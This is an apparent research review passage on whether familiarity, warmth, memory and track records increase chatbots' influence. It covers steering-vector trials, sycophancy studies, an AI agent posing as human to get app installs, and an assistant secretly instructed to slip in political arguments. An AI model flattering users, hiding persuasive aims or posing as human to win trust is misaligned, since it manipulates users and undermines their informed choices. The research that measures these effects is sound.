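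That kind of trust has limits. In research by Landes and colleagues, also cited in *Tailored to you*, people rarely adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. Self-reports may also overstate an AI's influence, because people who ask for advice are often already leaning one way. For example, a man who already wanted to call his brother can truthfully say that he followed the chatbot's suggestion to call.

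### Why a label is a weak stand-in for earned trust

Trust could add a lot to a chatbot's influence even though experiments find that AI labels have small effects. Labels probably shift trust only within a narrow range, and the Bayesian formula implies that the same shift matters more when trust is already high. The woman who starts with a 0.30 belief that her industry will cut jobs hears about a survey that would favour that claim by 100 to 1 if it were genuine. If a label raises her estimate that the survey is genuine from 0.5 to 0.6, her resulting belief rises from 0.46 to 0.51. If a year of good answers raises that estimate from 0.85 to 0.95, her resulting belief rises from 0.73 to 0.88.

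Earned trust can also change people's habits, such as how often they check answers, but a single conversation is too short for a label at the top of the screen to do that. The people who checked answers in Liao and Sundar's experiment were using an unfamiliar assistant and had a button for checking in front of them. A regular user might rarely think to look for that button.

A regular user's response to a warning about the AI's motives is harder to predict. Unlike the participants in these experiments, she can weigh the warning against a long record of the AI's advice, though that record is weak evidence of goodwill. She might even react more strongly than a stranger, because she would have more past advice to reconsider.

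The effect of a pleasant tone could grow or fade over time, which a ten-minute conversation can't show. Someone may enjoy a chatbot's hundredth compliment less than its first, yet still miss the chatbot if it disappears. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month-long experiment with relationship-seeking models, found that participants enjoyed the conversations less over time but remained attached.

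Random assignment also differs from everyday use because it gives the warm chatbot both to people who enjoy warmth and to people who find it irritating, and the average effect includes both groups. Outside an experiment, irritated users switch to something else or turn the warmth off. People still talking to a warm chatbot after a year are disproportionately those who like it, so its manner may influence them more than it influences the average participant.

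## Experiments on what repeated use does to closeness and advice-taking

Several teams have paid people to talk to a chatbot regularly for between five days and four weeks, and asked them along the way how they felt about it and whether they took its advice. In most of these trials, everyone used a chatbot repeatedly, and the researchers randomly assigned only the kind of chatbot. This design can show whether a warm chatbot creates more attachment than a cold one, but it gives much weaker evidence about the effect of repeated use, because people's answers can change during a trial for other reasons.

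In *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions*, Pi and Hunter (2026) reviewed 17 studies and found that most compared only the start with the end, while few tracked how people changed in between. In three large trials, participants answered the same questions after every session or every week, so the results can show whether liking, closeness and advice-taking rise together.

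### Turning friendliness up and down

The largest of the three, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, comes from researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. They used a steering vector to try to change a model's manner without changing its abilities. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another such list on about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. Adding this list to the model's internal numbers made the model friendlier, and subtracting it made the model more detached. The friendly versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of their own and gradually revealed more about themselves.

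Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to drop them. When simulated users asked a chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The trial used five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Two were steered to be friendly, two were steered to be detached, and one was unaltered. The steered versions scored within 2% to 5% of the original on most of twelve standard tests, which covered knowledge, reasoning and coding, among other things. The trial therefore comes close to varying the relationship while holding capability constant, but not all the way, because the friendlier a version was, the more readily it told users what they wanted to hear.

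The 2,028 participants, chosen to be representative of UK adults, talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed their own lives or debated UK policy, and whether the model received summaries of earlier conversations. The table compares the friendly versions with the detached ones, averaged over the four weeks.

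| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Friendly minus detached (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (may be chance) |
| Feeling understood by it and connected to it | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Reliance on it | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |

Reliance is the measure closest to advice-taking. It combined whether people wished they could discuss problems or decisions with the AI between sessions and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. A friendly manner made people feel much better understood, but it changed reliance by only 2.7 points, a small difference that was barely statistically significant.

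The topic mattered more. People who discussed their own lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. But personal conversations also give people more advice they can act on than policy debates do, such as how to handle a quarrel with a colleague the next morning, so the gap doesn't by itself show that confiding in a chatbot makes people rely on it.

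Attachment was highest with the moderately friendly version, and the friendliest one put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models from different companies and found that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of friendliness. Llama-3.1-70B was far smaller than the leading models of its time, so people don't need an excellent model to become attached. The mediocre chatbot that the woman has confided in for a year would be at little disadvantage in this respect.

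### Liking and attachment over a month

In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the detached ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the detached ones more so. Helpfulness ratings held steady.

Sadness at parting, by contrast, rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the friendly ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good, so it may reflect the coming loss more than a steadily deepening bond. The feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, also faster with the friendly versions.

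The researchers also measured attachment without relying on self-reports. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time and earned participants nothing, but 44% did it. The moderately friendly version drew the most goodbyes. People reported feeling sadder about parting from the friendly versions than from the detached ones, but on average the friendly versions did not draw detectably more goodbyes.

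A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session with the AI and then answered a follow-up survey after about a month without it. After a month of conversations, people who had talked to a friendly version scored 4.9 points higher than people with a detached one on questions about whether AI in general is really conscious, has emotions and can feel pleasure or pain. After a single session, the difference was 0.9 points and could easily have been chance. Most people in the month-long trial still thought that AI was not conscious.

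This counts as influence under the broad definition, even though nobody had asked the AI to argue that it was conscious. One explanation is that people who grow close to a chatbot start to believe it has a mind. A more mundane one is that the friendly versions talked as if they had feelings, and people who had twenty conversations heard this far more often than people who had one. The trial can't separate these explanations because the bond and the repeated message came together.

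The comparison between a month and a single session has other weaknesses. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to them, so the groups may have differed from the start. The month-long group also answered questions straight after their last conversation, while the single-session group answered about a month after their only one. If a single friendly conversation had shifted people's beliefs for a week or two, the follow-up would have missed it.

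### Five days with and without memory

A shorter trial in *Tailored to you*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, looked directly at advice. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, on set topics such as boundaries or how to repair a strained friendship. One group's chatbot kept no information from previous days. A second group's chatbot received summaries of the previous days' conversations. A third group's chatbot used a personal profile that the researchers generated from a long survey about each participant's personality, habits and life events.

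In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it as more competent and useful, by about 0.15 points each time. Advice uptake (how ready people said they were to accept and act on the chatbot's suggestions) also rose, by 0.08 points per session. Whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions made no detectable difference to how fast any of these ratings grew.

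People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the AI. The steering trial had a similar result. Participants rated how well the AI seemed to remember them at 84 out of 100 when it had a memory and 33 when it did not, yet memory had no detectable effect on how much they liked the AI or how helpful they found it. It did make them see the AI as slightly more of a friend. These results fit the political experiments, in which personalisation added less than a point to persuasion, and they count against the idea that a chatbot influences people mainly by remembering them.

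After the first session, personalisation had reduced advice uptake by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 points in the profile group, compared with the group without personalisation. Uptake in the group without personalisation rose by about that much over the whole five days. The profile group later made up roughly half of its gap.

The researchers suggest that people may find a chatbot presumptuous if it seems to know them before they have built any rapport. This could explain the profile group's reaction, but it doesn't explain the memory group's well, because that group's chatbot had nothing to remember in the first session. As the researchers note, both chatbots were given the same instructions for personalising replies, so the wording of those instructions may have made the advice less welcome.

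The number of personal details people shared did rise faster when the chatbot remembered earlier days, but they did not describe those conversations as more intimate. A company could therefore learn more about its users without making them feel closer to its product. That information might help the company persuade them later, even if closeness has no effect on persuasion.

On the last day, the researchers tested whether people would accept bad suggestions. The chatbot proposed unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants believed part of their bonus depended on picking plausible ones. People in the personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than anyone else. Those in the memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and may be due to chance. The researchers ran the test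 only once, so it can't show whether five days of conversation had made people less careful.

The trial also can't show that repeated use caused the rises in closeness and advice uptake, because every group used the chatbot repeatedly. People may have become better at asking for advice, preferred some of the later topics, or given more generous ratings as the questions grew familiar. About one in ten people who finished the first session dropped out before the end, and the researchers analysed only those who stayed, so the results may exclude some people whom the chatbot was starting to annoy.

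### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial on flattering advice with 1,364 Americans. Three groups had twelve conversations over three weeks with GPT-4o, which was set up to agree with the user, stay neutral or challenge the user's reasoning. A fourth group had no conversations. The researchers chose situations in which agreement could do harm, such as a plan to end a friendship or a habit of going without sleep. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

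People who talked to the agreeable version said they were more likely to act on its advice than people who talked to the neutral or challenging ones. They also came closer to treating it as a substitute for friends and family. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how inclined they were to ask the AI for personal advice and how inclined they were to ask people close to them. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller with the agreeable version than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted for the full three weeks.

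Feeling understood statistically accounted for more than half of this difference, while feeling more certain accounted for none of it. This suggests a social reason for turning to the AI, but the evidence is indirect because Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned whether people were flattered, not whether they felt understood. People who already trusted AI advice did not respond more strongly to the flattery than others did, whereas in the debunking experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more.

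Users' intentions to follow an agreeable chatbot's advice are also poor evidence that it influenced them, because it mostly endorses what they were already inclined to do. A neutral chatbot that talked one in ten users out of dropping an old friend would have influenced behavior more, even if its users reported being less willing to act on its advice.

In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three styles without knowing which was which, and 55% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Agreeing with people may therefore increase a chatbot's influence mainly by bringing them back.

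The three trials measured overlapping things, but the measures did not move together:

| Trial | Rose with repeated use | Did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Steering trial, four weeks | Sadness at parting | Feeling understood (fell), helpfulness |
| *Tailored to you*, five days | Closeness, competence, usefulness, advice uptake | How appropriate the replies seemed |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Feeling understood, with the agreeable and neutral versions | Intention to act on advice, helpfulness, mood, certainty |

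The trials had conflicting results on two measures. Feeling understood rose in one trial and fell in another, and willingness to take advice rose over five days but not over three weeks. The trials used different models, topics and questions, which may fully explain the conflicts.

Another possibility is that people form most of their opinion of a chatbot in the first few conversations. The steering trial offers some support for this. People with the friendly versions saw the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14.5 points out of 100, and this view had formed by the end of the first week and then held steady. If advice-taking follows the same pattern, the five-day trial measured the rise and the three-week trial mostly measured the period after it. A chatbot might then have little more of this advantage after a year of use than after a week. However, the gap in reliance between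 people who discussed their own lives and people who discussed policy grew over time, which suggests that longer use does matter, though four weeks is too short to settle the question.

### Who becomes attached, and to which chatbot

Some people become far more attached to chatbots than others, and the kind of chatbot explains only part of the difference. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. An early version of the paper reported that the voices reduced emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation and a sense of needing the chatbot. The current version reports no significant effect of the assigned voice or topic.

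People who chose to use the chatbot more did end the month more dependent on it, with daily use ranging from about one minute to 28. So did people who trusted the chatbot more. But Fang and colleagues measured trust only once, at the end of the month, so trust could as easily be a result of dependence as a cause. The same is true of heavy use, since people may talk to a chatbot for longer because they have already come to need it.

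Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games, for ten minutes a day over 21 days. Most of these trials lack such a comparison group. On average, Replika had no detectable effect on people's social lives. Among those who used it, people with a stronger desire for social connection saw more human qualities in the chatbot. Those who saw more human qualities in it also reported larger effects on their dealings with family and friends.

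Guingrich and Graziano did not test whether anyone took Replika's advice, but their results suggest that three weeks of assigned use creates a strong response in some people and very little in others. If influence depends on attachment, a companion app could mainly influence a small share of its users, and most of that influence would not show up in an average over paid volunteers.

It is also unclear whether people become attached to one particular chatbot or to chatbots of a certain kind. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used the companion services Replika or Character.AI chat once a week with a plain new chatbot. It ran on GPT-4.1 with a few lines of instructions and remembered earlier chats. At first, people saw the new chatbot quite differently from their own companion. Their views of the two began to converge in the third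 week, and how someone saw their own companion strongly predicted how they would see the new one.

This is in tension with treating irreplaceability as a mark of a close relationship. If a generic chatbot can start to resemble a long-standing companion after three short meetings, a company's users may be easier to lose than their attachment suggests, and a rival could win them over within a month. But the evidence is thin. Only 84 people remained by the fourth week, and those who found the new chatbot disappointing had the most reason to leave. Hwang and colleagues also had no control group, so people may have drifted back towards the way they usually answer such questions. People may also see two chatbots similarly but care more about losing one of them.

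### From attachment to persuasion

Even within one person, signs of attachment can move in opposite directions. In the steering trial, liking for the AI and sadness at parting from it both rose over the month for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. For another 14%, liking rose while sadness fell, and the remaining 23% liked the AI less but grew sadder to part from it. Some of this is noise, because participants were grouped only by the direction of change, so even a tiny drift counted. Still, for more than a third of participants, either measure alone would have been misleading about the direction of the other.

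Measuring closeness is therefore a poor substitute for measuring influence directly. One possible reason, based on Mayer and colleagues' account of trust, is that a warm chatbot may convince a user that it means well without convincing her that it is competent. Consistent with this, people in the steering trial felt better understood by the friendly versions but did not find them more helpful.

Advice-taking comes nearer to influence than closeness does, but these trials mostly relied on people's own reports of what they had done, or would do, with advice they had sought. The chatbots had no aim of their own in giving it, whereas persuasion often pushes people towards a conclusion they did not ask for and may not like. The trials don't show whether a user who has happily taken a chatbot's suggestions about her sister for months would also accept its recommendation of a pension fund or a political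 candidate.

The researchers who ran the steering trial did collect data that could help show whether a bond makes a deliberate attempt at persuasion more likely to succeed. Each week, participants talked with the AI about moral dilemmas, whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether to carry on with the study. In the policy debates, the AI always argued for the proposal, and people rated their support before and after. The researchers have reserved their analysis of the weekly influence tasks for a separate paper, so none of these trials has reported a result on this question yet.

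Those data would allow an unusually good test of whether a growing relationship adds to persuasion, because the friendly and detached versions had nearly the same abilities and people were assigned to them at random. If the friendly versions raised larger donations in the fourth week but not in the first, that would be evidence that it does. The evidence would not be conclusive, because the friendly versions also flattered people more, and flattery might increase donations without any bond.

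A cleaner test would use the same chatbot for everyone and vary only its history with the user. Researchers would randomly assign some people to use it for several weeks and others to use it for the first time on the day of the test, then have it make the same case to both groups. The case would need to be on a subject the chatbot had not already advised the first group about, because otherwise those people would have heard more of the argument.

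## Experiments that build familiarity first and then try to influence

A few studies let people get used to a chatbot, or to a partner they believed was human, before it tried to influence them. None varies only how long people have known the persuader. But unlike the trials of closeness and advice-taking, they all include something close to an attempt at persuasion, and most also measure trust or try to change it.

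### A recipe assistant that recommends lemonade

Ischen and colleagues ran an early study of this kind with an assistant much simpler than a language model, which followed a fixed script and took its recipes from an online database. Every weekday for three weeks, adults in the Netherlands got an email inviting them to chat with the assistant, which asked what they felt like eating and suggested a dish. On days 5, 10 and 15, it also recommended a lemonade from Belvoir, a real but little-known brand, and participants rated their trust in the assistant, their attitude to the brand and how likely they were to consider buying it. The analysis covers 242 people who answered all three questionnaires.

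Trust was fairly high from the start and hardly changed, averaging 4.76, 4.74 and 4.81 on a seven-point scale. Attitudes to the brand rose from 4.55 to 4.91. Each time, people who trusted the assistant more also liked the brand more, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.53. But some people give generous ratings to everything, which would produce the same correlations without any persuasion.

Ischen and colleagues dealt with this problem by using a cross-lagged analysis, which compares people with themselves. Suppose a man's trust ratings average 5 and his brand ratings average 4, but on day 10 he rates his trust at 6. The analysis tests whether his brand rating on day 15 is then above 4, after allowing for how far above 4 it already was on day 10. It also tests whether his attitude to the brand on one occasion predicts his trust on the next.

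The one such link was that people whose trust was above their own average on day 10 tended to have a better attitude to the brand on day 15 (coefficient 0.34, standard error 0.11, p = 0.002, where zero would mean no link). Trust on day 5 did not detectably predict attitudes on day 10, and trust never predicted later interest in buying the lemonade. Attitudes to the brand didn't predict later trust, which is some evidence against the idea that people came to trust the assistant because they liked its lemonade. However, the statistical model fitted the data rather poorly, so the coefficient is less certain than it looks from the small p-value.

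Comparing people with themselves removes the influence of stable traits, such as a trusting nature, but not of things that change from week to week. A run of good dinners in the second week could have raised someone's trust in the assistant and also put them in a better mood when they rated the lemonade. Randomly giving some people a more trustworthy assistant would have spread the good dinners evenly between the groups.

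The rise in attitudes to the brand is also hard to interpret because every participant received the recommendations. People may have warmed to the name just from seeing it several times. The researchers asked about two brands that the assistant never mentioned, which could have served as a comparison, but they analysed only the ratings of Belvoir.

The paper concludes that persuasion doesn't happen "at first sight" and needs some interaction first. The data can't show this, because participants didn't rate the brand before the first recommendation. The study also couldn't test whether more frequent use builds trust. Participants earned a bonus for completing most of the daily chats, and they averaged 4.7 out of a possible 5 a week, so frequency of use hardly varied.

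### Four weekly conversations in Italy

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) was a larger study that used real language models and subjects people care about more. Each of 770 Italian adults had four conversations, a week apart, with the same model about the same subject, which was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral.

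After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a related charity.

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) analyzed these data and found that convictions were stable. People who started out highly convinced rarely became much less so, and a typical rating moved by about 10 points between sessions. Reports of changed opinions varied much more from person to person. About a third of that variation was explained by trust in language models, personality, the emotional tone of the conversation and other measures. Trust was the best predictor, measured by participants' ratings of statements such as "I tend to trust LLMs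 more than other people."

The two ratings of persuasion disagree, so this result may not show that trust makes people easier to persuade. People who trust AI may just be more willing to credit it with changing their minds. Someone can say that a conversation changed her opinion a lot and still be just as convinced of her original arguments. Carrillo and colleagues accept this and treat the rating of changed opinion as a measure of feeling influenced. The title of their paper makes a stronger claim, that language models can persuade only susceptible people.

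Being influenced by AI could also lead people to trust it, rather than the other way around. Participants rated their trust just before each conversation, but from the second week on, they had already had at least one earlier conversation. Someone who felt that last week's chat had given her a new perspective might trust AI more this week because of it. Even in the first week, some participants probably trusted AI because it had convinced them of things before the study began.

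The analysis can't separate these possibilities because its main regression treats trust as a fixed trait. The data are public, so other researchers could run a cross-lagged analysis like the one in the lemonade study. That could at least check whether a rise in someone's trust tends to come before or after a rise in felt influence. But participants rated their trust only in language models in general, and someone can trust AI in general while losing patience with the model she has been assigned.

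The conversations were also a poor test of persuasion, because the researchers didn't tell the models which side to argue for. They gave the models a hidden instruction to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments, keep replies to about 100 words and never let the participant change the subject. The website encouraged participants to challenge the AI. It isn't surprising that people kept their convictions when nobody was trying to move them toward a particular view. Of the 2,644 people who registered, the researchers kept only those who completed all four weeks and passed the quality checks, so people who found the conversations irritating or useless are likely to be missing.

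### Giving an AI a good or bad record

Researchers can avoid reverse causation by deciding how trustworthy an AI will be. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did this with psychology students in a single sitting. The students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in most experiments. Over the first four discussions, the researchers controlled how often the adviser argued for the right answer. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

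The most informative of their experiments randomly assigned 420 students to an AI adviser that was right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all four. It also varied whether students saw the correct answer after each discussion, and whether the AI argued for its answer or only stated it. On the fifth question, which students had already answered correctly with 95% confidence on average, the AI always recommended the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to it.

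| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| AI argues, students see correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| AI argues, students don't see them | 38% | 48% |
| AI only states an answer, students see correct answers | 25% | 6% |
| AI only states an answer, students don't see them | 19% | 16% |

When students could see how the AI had performed, its record made a very large difference. Two-thirds of those with a reliable adviser gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. The reliable adviser behaved like the dishonest adviser in Sobel's model, which is accurate until it tells the lie that matters, and the students had weak defences against it. Both groups had the same AI model, so the gap of 46 percentage points came from the record, not from capability.

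When students didn't see the correct answers, the record made no detectable difference. The AI that had been wrong every time did slightly better than the one that had been right, though this could easily have been chance. Students didn't learn to distrust it after four conversations of bad arguments. Users of everyday assistants often don't see the correct answers either. The woman who asks her old chatbot whether to leave her job may not find out for years, if ever, whether its advice was good.

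The experiment also roughly compares the effects of trust and argument. Among students who saw the correct answers, a discredited AI that could argue persuaded 21%, and a reliable AI that only stated an answer persuaded 25%. In this setting, a good record was about as persuasive as the ability to argue. An AI with both was far more persuasive than an AI with only one.

Whether trust multiplies the effect of arguments depends on how the effect is measured. A good record raised the persuasion rate by 46 percentage points when the AI could argue and by 19 when it couldn't, which looks like multiplication. But it raised the odds of persuasion about eightfold when the AI could argue and fivefold when it couldn't, and Jones and colleagues couldn't statistically distinguish those two effects. With 39 to 61 students in each group, the experiment was too small to settle the question.

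Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting an AI and lose that trust when they see it fail, rather than starting with no trust and building it up. Two of their earlier experiments, which used questions students were unsure about, support this. An AI with a perfect visible record persuaded 95% of students, hardly more than the 90% it persuaded when nobody saw its record. But both figures were near the maximum, leaving little room for trust to help. On the harder test, where students were confident, the AI persuaded 67% of those who had seen it succeed and only 38% of those who had a reliable adviser but couldn't see its record. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, but it suggests that people can gain trust in an AI as well as lose it.

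A good record seems to help a capable persuader more than a less capable one. In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human participants in the same role. The AI persuaded people 83% of the time and the humans 65%, and a good record increased the AI's influence more than the humans'.

These results concern trust in an adviser's accuracy, built up over a few minutes. There was almost no closeness, and a typical discussion in the first experiment lasted little more than a minute. When the AI had been wrong four times in that experiment, students thought it about equally likely that it was making mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. They could therefore learn from its record how far to rely on it, but not whether it was incompetent or dishonest, which would matter if they had to decide whether to trust it on another subject.

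### A week with two partners

Trust in *Do People Trust AI Assistants* rested on being right, but a small study of fraud, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), tested trust built through friendly conversation. It simulated the stage of a romance scam in which a stranger wins someone's trust, though the conversations were platonic and nobody lost money. For seven days, each participant texted two partners, a trained member of the research team's university and an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants believed that both were human.

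On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants, compared with 18% for the human. Participants also rated the AI higher on a combined measure of trust and connection (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and weaker for how reliable they thought each partner was.

Only 22 of the 32 people who enrolled completed the study, so those percentages represent about ten people for the AI and four for the human. The paper gives no range of uncertainty for the difference. With so few people, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 65% for the AI and from 7% to 39% for the human.

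Each person met both partners, so the strength of the evidence also depends on how many people installed both apps. If everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people installed only one app, all of them the AI's, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, then ten people installed only the AI's app and four installed only the human's, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

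The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with a different reason for bringing it up. More people may have wanted a productivity app, which could explain some of the difference in compliance.

Even if a larger study confirmed the result, it would be hard to tell whether capability or trust explained it. Both partners had talked with the participant for a week, so the length of the relationship can't explain the gap. The partners differed in how well they built the relationship. Participants described the AI as attentive, positive and a good listener, and sent it between 70% and 80% of all their messages. The AI built trust through conversational skill, which is a capability. That skill could have raised compliance through the trust built over the week, or directly, by helping the AI phrase the final request well. Separating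 these two effects would have required the same AI to make the same request of some participants on the first day.

The AI's advantage over the human partners also reflects a difference in effort. The human partners did this work as part of their regular jobs, after six hours of training, while the AI could give every participant its full attention. Gressel and colleagues note that real scammers have far more practice and stronger motives, so the AI's advantage over them might be smaller.

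It also matters that participants thought the AI they were trusting was a person with a job, a family and feelings, who could be a friend. Kleinert and colleagues found that people felt less close to a conversation partner they believed was an AI, so an AI that disclosed it was one might have done worse. When participants learned that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly, and some had briefly suspected it during the week. Nearly all of those who had voiced doubts had decided that it was human after all.

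### Eight weeks of covert argument

In the largest experiment on a familiar assistant, Velez and colleagues gave registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota a chatbot for their ordinary tasks and then secretly changed its instructions. They built a platform much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and file uploads, and ran it on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic. New users could give the assistant a summary of their preferences written by the AI they already used.

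For the first four weeks, the assistant was neutral on the experiment's main subject, and the researchers paid people to use it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody with no conditions attached;
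- 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant;
- 632 people also kept the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

The secret instructions told the assistant to add a sentence or two of argument when a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, but at most once per conversation. The researchers chose basic income as the topic because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday questions about money and work. In the final survey, the first two groups chatted with a bot about autumn instead.

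Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. In a referendum on the survey question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

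The covert campaign didn't seem to build up an effect through repetition, either. The researchers asked one of their questions about basic income every week, and they detected no difference between the covert group and the others in any of the weekly surveys.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

Part of the explanation is that many people never encountered the argument. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised that share to 60% by the end. Even so, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

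The average effect of 0.034 SD includes all the people whom the argument never reached. To estimate the effect on those it did reach, Velez and colleagues divided by the difference in exposure between the groups. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of having at least one conversation in which the assistant argued the intended side by 51 percentage points:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067

The result is 0.068 SD with unrounded figures. The calculation assumes that the secret instructions affected only people who encountered an argument because of them.

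The tenfold gap between the covert campaign and the open conversation therefore has two parts. Limited exposure halved the campaign's effect, and among the people it reached, its arguments were only about a fifth as effective as the open conversation. If its arguments had been equally effective, the campaign would have moved the whole group by about 0.18 SD instead of 0.034.

The covert arguments were also much shorter. The sentences mentioning basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People who saw the covert argument saw it between two and three times on average, so they may have read about 150 words in total, in short pieces over weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that an AI persuades by giving many facts close together, and a remark at the end of an answer about a household budget is too short for that.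 It also gives the user little chance to object and read a reply.

Fading may explain some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas someone in the covert group might have last encountered an argument a month earlier. Among people who had an opportunity to encounter one in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those who did was 0.14 SD, double the overall figure but still well below 0.36. This comparison is weaker than the main one because people's own use of the assistant determined who was included.

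More frequent arguments didn't have a larger effect. The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would give the assistant to persuade them. The third with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the campaign didn't influence them any more than the bottom third.

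A smaller experiment on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle to persuasion. During the third week, before the basic-income study began, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It secretly argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the rest a balanced account. The covert version moved views by 0.17 SD, five times as far as the basic-income campaign moved the whole covert group. Three weeks later, 0.10 SD of the effect remained. By the end of the study, nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, the effect was no longer detectable. An assistant with hidden aims can therefore persuade people when they have a real conversation with it about the subject, but they seldom start one in ordinary use.

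A company that wants to discuss basic income with its regular users therefore has to wait for an opening or force the subject into the conversation, and forcing it makes the persuasion easier to notice.

### Trust in the platform and signs of suspicion

If trust gives a familiar assistant its influence, the covert campaign should have worked better on people who trusted the platform beforehand. The estimated effect was larger among those people (0.060 SD) than among those who didn't trust it (0.021 SD), but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38). That p-value implies that trust might have added as much as about 0.13 SD or slightly reduced the effect. Because the campaign's effects were so small, any increase due to trust would be hard to detect even in an experiment with thousands of people. The researchers also didn't assign people their level of trust, so even a clear difference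 would have been open to the same doubts as the results from Italy.

The estimated effect was also larger among people who had used the platform most in the first four weeks. That could be because familiarity increased the effect, but most of the differences between groups of users were too uncertain to interpret.

People in the covert group were more likely than those with the ordinary assistant to say that their assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). Yet they reported trusting the platform just as much and sent about as many messages during the study, though the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week. Without the payments, some of them might have left. Even with a restrained campaign, the harm to a company from losing users might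 outweigh the benefit of changing opinions.

The open conversation was a far more obvious attempt at persuasion. People rated it 1.55 SD higher than the chat about autumn for trying to persuade them and 1.28 SD higher for bias, yet it changed their views ten times as much as the covert campaign did. As in Costello and colleagues' debunking experiments, persuasion worked even when people recognised it.

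### Familiar and unfamiliar persuaders

It would be easy to read this experiment as a contest between a trusted assistant and a persuasive stranger, which the stranger won by ten to one. The covert arguments came from the assistant people had used for months, while the open conversation was with a separate chatbot inside the final survey. But the two differed in several other ways:

| | Covert campaign | Open conversation |
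|---|---|---|
| Persuader | The familiar assistant | A separate chatbot in the survey |
| How the subject came up | When an everyday conversation gave an opening | The researchers assigned it |
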